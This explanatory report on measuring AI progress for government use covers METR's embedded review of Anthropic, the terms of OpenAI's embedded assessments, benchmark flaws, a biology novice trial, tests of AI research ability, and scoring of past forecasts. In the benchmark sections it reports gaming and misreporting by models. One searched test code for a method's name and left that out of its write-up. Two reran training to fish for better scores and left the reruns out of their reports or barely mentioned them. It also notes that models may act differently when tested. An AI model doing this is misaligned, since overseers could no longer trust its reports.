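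METR based its finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on an unusually close look at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks ending on 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

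METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal index are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

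The range matters for planning. In the 18 months it takes to make a rule, Anthropic's models would improve as much as they used to in 20 months if the true ratio is 1.1, 34 months if it is 1.9, and 52 months if it is 2.9.

Mowshowitz argues that a one-off jump with no lasting change of pace could explain the results from public models alone, but that the results from unreleased internal models rule this out. Including the unreleased models also helped raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. A government that tested only released models would have been less likely to detect the change.

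Tracking compute would not have revealed the explanation either. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

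Anthropic's code output is another sign of AI's help. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of research. But Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). As a rough illustration, if research output is the geometric mean of coding and everything else, and only coding rises 8-fold, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may write longer programs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and direct tests of AI's research ability also conflict.

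### The redactions and the risk report

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning that relied on it, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Even with the redacted evidence, readers might not reach a firm conclusion, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

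The same visit led to a dispute over Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

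The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

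METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and for counting one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. After two such reviews, a government would be unwise to accept a company's statement that it is below a threshold without asking for the estimate, the range and the raw data. If the estimate is 1.97 with an uncertainty of several tenths, the true value is as likely as not to be above a threshold of 2.

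### What embedded assessors can see

Outsiders have more access than in 2025, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators needed its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it called employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic, compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

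In September, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

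The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, and says that Transluce's access is not employee-like. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and will report what OpenAI granted or refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about unreleased models.

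NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

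Companies do have a reason to be careful. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. But a ban on publishing results about unreleased models keeps a government from learning much of what it would want to know, since those models are often the most capable.

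Apollo and Transluce are also mainly studying whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't, so their reports may contain little about capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is closer to what a capability tracker needs. It proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents, and that embedded evaluators monitor the figures.

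A government could also ask for reports the public won't see. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an unredacted version will exist. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence missing from METR's report without revealing it to competitors.

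## Checking whether the measures can be trusted

A capability measure can mislead even when the people who run it are careful and honest. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings, which range from biased datasets to developers gaming the results. Officials can check a score for signs of six common problems.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
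| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation | The best models' scores bunch together near the ceiling | Add harder tasks while the best model still fails many of the current ones |
| Leaked questions | A model does much better on old public questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | Keep questions private, or write new ones after the model's training ends |
| Faulty questions | Strong models agree with each other but not with the answer key | Have experts check the disputed questions |
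| Weak model elicitation | The score jumps when testers change the software or raise the token limit | Try several set-ups and report all the results |
| Selective reporting | The result comes without the number of attempts | Ask for every run, and for a plan published before the test |
| Training aimed at the test | The score rises but performance on related work doesn't | Use a second test that looks nothing like the first |

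Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### How the problems showed up in 2026

A test can become saturated within months. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the second version. The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because tests contain mistakes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, considers the coding benchmark SWE-bench effectively saturated at Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%. He gives the example of ImageNet, where about 6% of the labels in the validation set are wrong or ambiguous. A model that recognised every image correctly might score only 94%, so a government that waited for 100% before replacing the test might never replace it.

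Mistakes can be much more common than that. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. If the broken tasks reject every correct solution, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 63%. If they accept wrong solutions, the score is too high. Nobody can correct the score without checking the tasks themselves.

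Strong models can help find errors in a benchmark's answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 12 models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. The answer key was wrong on 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the answer the models shared was right on 61. This method can't catch mistakes the models also make, so someone also has to audit whole benchmarks. Epoch AI began such audits in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that one batch of reviews verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and reached no verdict on four others for lack of information.

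Leaked questions push test scores up. If a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test and can solve half of the remaining questions, it scores 70%, but it would probably score about 50% on a new test of the same difficulty. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a likely case from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. Two models whose training data did not include the paper achieved at most 15% of the published method's gain. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably did include it, did better by partly rebuilding that method. Its write-up never mentioned the method, but it had searched the test's code for the method's name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory.

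Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public part of ARC, a reasoning test in which models take a series of actions. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and eventually dropped older actions from its record. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. More computing power would not have fixed this, but it often raises scores, so OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows results at different levels of reasoning effort. If scores are still rising at the highest level, the test hasn't found the model's limit.

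Selective reporting is harder to spot because readers can't see the results that were left out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can generate research papers cheaply, submit many of them to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. The developers of a system called AI Scientist-v2 did better by disclosing that they had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one had scored high enough for acceptance.

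Models can also be selective when they write up their own work. On InnovationEval, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Even without access to a test's questions, a developer can train a model on similar tasks. This is easier in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found since 2024 may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check. Giving models ordinary work is one way to find out. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and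 concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a further report in November, in which none of six models met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Training aimed at tests may partly explain why models with high scores fell short, but ordinary work also has vaguer instructions and no clear score.

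### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, choose representative tasks, and justify the claim that the score measures it. This is especially hard in biology. Models beat experts on written questions about laboratory problems, but governments want to know whether a model could help an untrained person do the laboratory work.

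*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from, and Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not pick a more favourable one later.

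That outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take more than 600 people.

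Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But a person who gets through one step is more likely to reach the next, so the 22 comparisons overlap a lot and are weaker evidence than they seem. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Mid-2025 models therefore probably gave novices modest help at most, and a tenfold effect on such tasks looks very unlikely.

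The upper limit of 2.6 doesn't apply to later models. Bad advice was part of what held participants back in 2025. When they had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Later models should make fewer of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models had already reduced them. But participants also lacked practical skills, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Improved written advice may help less with those skills, although a future model that gives good guidance from live video might help.

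People also have to learn how to use a model. All participants got four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Users with more practice might have got better results from the same models.

The work was easier in the trial than it would be for someone acting alone, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A government deciding on biosecurity rules in December 2026 can use the trial as a 2025 baseline and as a reason not to infer practical help from quiz scores, but not as evidence that current models are safe. For that it would need a new trial, preferably with more people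 and with progress through the steps as a main outcome, because so few people finish.

### Three tests of whether AI can do AI research

Three careful studies from the second half of 2026 seem to disagree on whether AI can do AI research. A model beat human experts in one study, but models fell far short of human work in the other two.

The favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. Twenty-four experts attempted the problems under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline.

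The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

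In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from the reruns. Correcting for both lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

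Kirgis and colleagues set the most open-ended task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked it to answer each in a new paper, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for each question. The original papers' authors graded the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

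| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | Kirgis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Improve a known score on eight problems | Invent a better training method | Answer a research question and write a paper |
| Comparison | Best expert attempt with the same budget | One successful published method | The standard of a top conference |
| Best result | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | 15% of the published gain | 2 out of 6 |
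| Question it answers | Can AI choose experiments well when the goal is clear? | Can AI find a new method as good as a recent human one? | Can AI carry out an open-ended project on its own? |

The three studies disagree mostly because they tested different abilities, much as the OECD's raters disagreed mostly because they read the question differently. The studies also used different models, but that explains only part of the disagreement. Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the level of the best experts. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7 on TasteVal, but on InnovationEval it abandoned an attempt to rebuild the published method, even though it had probably seen the paper in training.

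A clear score makes a large difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems the drop could be chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. But it fits what happened to Kirgis and colleagues' two agents, which had to judge the quality of their own work. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents had reviewing software that found many of the flaws the human graders later found, but they responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They did the engineering well, fixing nearly every technical fault and running hundreds of experiments without human help.

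TasteVal also doesn't show whether AI can come up with new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none had a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so a model could beat the experts without inventing anything. InnovationEval requires invention, but its baseline is a paper that succeeded. Many human projects fail, and Owen and Bye's summary gives no results for people who tried the same task with the same budget. A typical researcher might also have fallen well short of 15%.

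Even the pace of progress on TasteVal depends on the measure, so an official who sees only one measure would misjudge progress on the other. The compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, compared with the expert's, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. Models are quickly getting faster at reaching a good result but are improving more slowly at going beyond it.

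Each study has weaknesses that could favour its conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. They keep the problems secret to prevent leaks, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. InnovationEval has used only one published method so far. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, and their graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Still, they published the reviews, and the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance either.

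Two further tests covered choosing what to study, which TasteVal leaves out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between people. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models roughly matched people on broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches.

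The evidence supports telling a policymaker that AI can choose experiments about as well as experts when the goal is clear and easy to measure, but that by mid-2026 it had not shown it could run a whole research project. This fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, because AI can speed up a team without replacing it. The negative results may not last, because none of the three studies covers Fable 5.2, which came out in November, and by then AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and nobody has an equivalent check for whether an AI research project is worth pursuing.

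### How many measures should agree

There is no standard number of measures that should agree before officials report a capability, but simple arithmetic suggests three. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that AI has a certain capability. Their tests give a positive result 80% of the time if the capability is present and 20% of the time if it is absent. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4.

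| Independent positive results | Probability that the capability is present |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

The calculation works only if the tests fail for different reasons. Three benchmarks with the same leaked questions may provide no more evidence than one. Measures should count as independent only if they use different tasks, different scoring methods and, ideally, different testers. A company's internal benchmarks should together count as one measure unless outsiders can check them.

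When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it did not consider any of its time-horizon numbers for the model robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable, but those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so a government should have wanted one more source before treating the matter as settled.

A single result is sometimes enough to show that a model can do something, such as when it produces a proof that a computer can check or breaks into a well-defended test network under supervision. Officials then need further measures only to establish how reliably the model can do it, or whether it can do it in other settings.

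For everything else, officials should tell policymakers that a capability is "present" when at least three independent measures of it agree, including one based on realistic work or a trial with people. If an equally good measure disagrees, officials should explain why before they use the word. Two measures justify "probably present", and one justifies "possibly present". If the potential harm is serious, one measure also justifies an immediate review.

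## Scoring past predictions of AI progress against what happened

Even when three independent measures agree, they only show what AI can do now. A government that needs 18 months to make a rule has to predict what AI will be able to do by then. People have made such predictions since the 1950s, and many recent ones can be scored because they included probabilities and dates. Most of those made since 2022 underestimated the pace of progress, especially in mathematics. Many older predictions overestimated it, as did many about robots and society.

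### How to score a probability

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI and pandemics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

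The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

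The experts' odds were four times as high as the superforecasters', though the two groups' scores look similar. A government that starts a review whenever a risk passes 5% would have started one based on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'.

One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about one in 43 of the events they call 2.3% likely will happen, so judging calibration takes many forecasts.

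Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful, either. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Their average Brier score would be 0.21. To get a lower, better score, they would have to give higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones.

Good calibration overall can also hide a bias in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

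### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing computer programs. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could build a system for it within a year, so Levermore scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed another year for a lab to build the system.

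Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' answers implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). As a group, they predicted a pace of progress that was neither too slow nor too fast.

But a forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 29% chance, the researchers' average, would have scored about 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' 0.21. Levermore rounded many of the probabilities down, which probably made the researchers look a little worse. Still, they knew much more about how many of the tasks AI would master than about which ones.

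They tended to overestimate progress on games and robotics and underestimate it on language tasks. They had given AI at least an even chance of soon beating people at the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry as well as a person, but Levermore found that it had done none of these. AI had done six of the tasks they had given less than an even chance, including transcribing speech, writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. The average came out right because the list happened to contain both kinds of task, and a different mix could have made the same forecasts look too fast or too slow overall.

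The surveyed researchers predicted one of the longest waits for mathematics. The median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of proving and generating top theorems within 10 years, and a 50% chance within 50 years. OpenAI's papers on 372 open problems came out about 10 years after the survey. People had posed those problems, so AI may not yet have met the requirement to generate theorems, but the proofs arrived decades before most of the researchers expected them.

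### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them measured AI progress directly: the olympiad, the MATH set of competition mathematics problems, the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and the QuALITY test of reading long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
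| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58 when these forecasts are scored as yes-or-no events. Both are much worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' better record on AI does not justify governments ignoring superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and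 $3.50 from experts. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate. Their better record on AI may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

Individual forecasters of both kinds were also less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend rule.

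People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction by 2100 than people who did badly, so the results don't show whose long-term warnings to believe.

### One-year forecasts, for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025. It recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as mostly early in their careers and expecting a lot from AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

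| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This record is much better than the tournament's, but some of the forecasters answered after OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* separates them from those who answered before the announcement. The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. The forecast of 40% therefore looks accurate largely because some people answered after the biggest surprise.

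The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from the survey itself, which gave $4.7 billion as the starting point, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting point. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

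The forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

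Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI progress for years, came third out of the 421. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes being too optimistic on most of the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion. Cotra's capability forecasts for 2026, made in January, were too low instead. They included a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index by the end of the year, up from 154. The record had reached 174 by November, although the comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its method that month.

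Cotra had also listed ten tasks that AI might accomplish in 2026, rating five about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them in August, with more than four months left. AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's olympiad and finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. Cotra found no case of AI organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party. Overall, Cotra thought the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. Cotra added that easily specified tasks were easier to put on the list and are also easier for AI.

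### The expert panel and the mathematics problem

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Respondents give a range of probabilities and explain their reasoning, which makes LEAP more useful for scoring than a survey that asks only for a date.

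Many of LEAP's questions run to 2030 or 2040, but outcomes have already exceeded some of the forecasts. The results below come from the Forecasting Research Institute and Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
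| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result is weaker than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a score of 33%, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so the jump from 7% to 33% came from a single model getting four more answers right.

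The time-horizon forecast shows how the panel went wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every 7 months. That is close to METR's long-run trend, but METR had already found that horizons had been doubling about every 4 months since 2023, a rate that would give about 6.5 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

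Todd, who sits on the panel and forecast 6 hours for the same question, gives a similar explanation for his earlier errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. On FrontierMath he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

Forecasters did worst on open problems in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in the field. Todd dates AI's first solution to one of the seven to September 2026, less than two years after the survey.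 The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

A median of 2054 still allows for a solution by 2026, and nobody can give the researchers a Brier score without their probabilities for 2026. LEAP did ask for probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers 277 experts, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. That forecast scores 0.81. Todd had given 7%, which scores 0.86, because he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

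The LEAP experts disagreed widely about the same question. For 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. An official who asked three or four of them in 2025 could have heard very different answers depending on which ones they chose.

### Scenario writers and company leaders

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, with dates and numbers, how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. Many readers thought this timeline was far too fast. Its authors have graded the scenario three times by estimating the "pace of progress", or how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of 65%, for example, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months.

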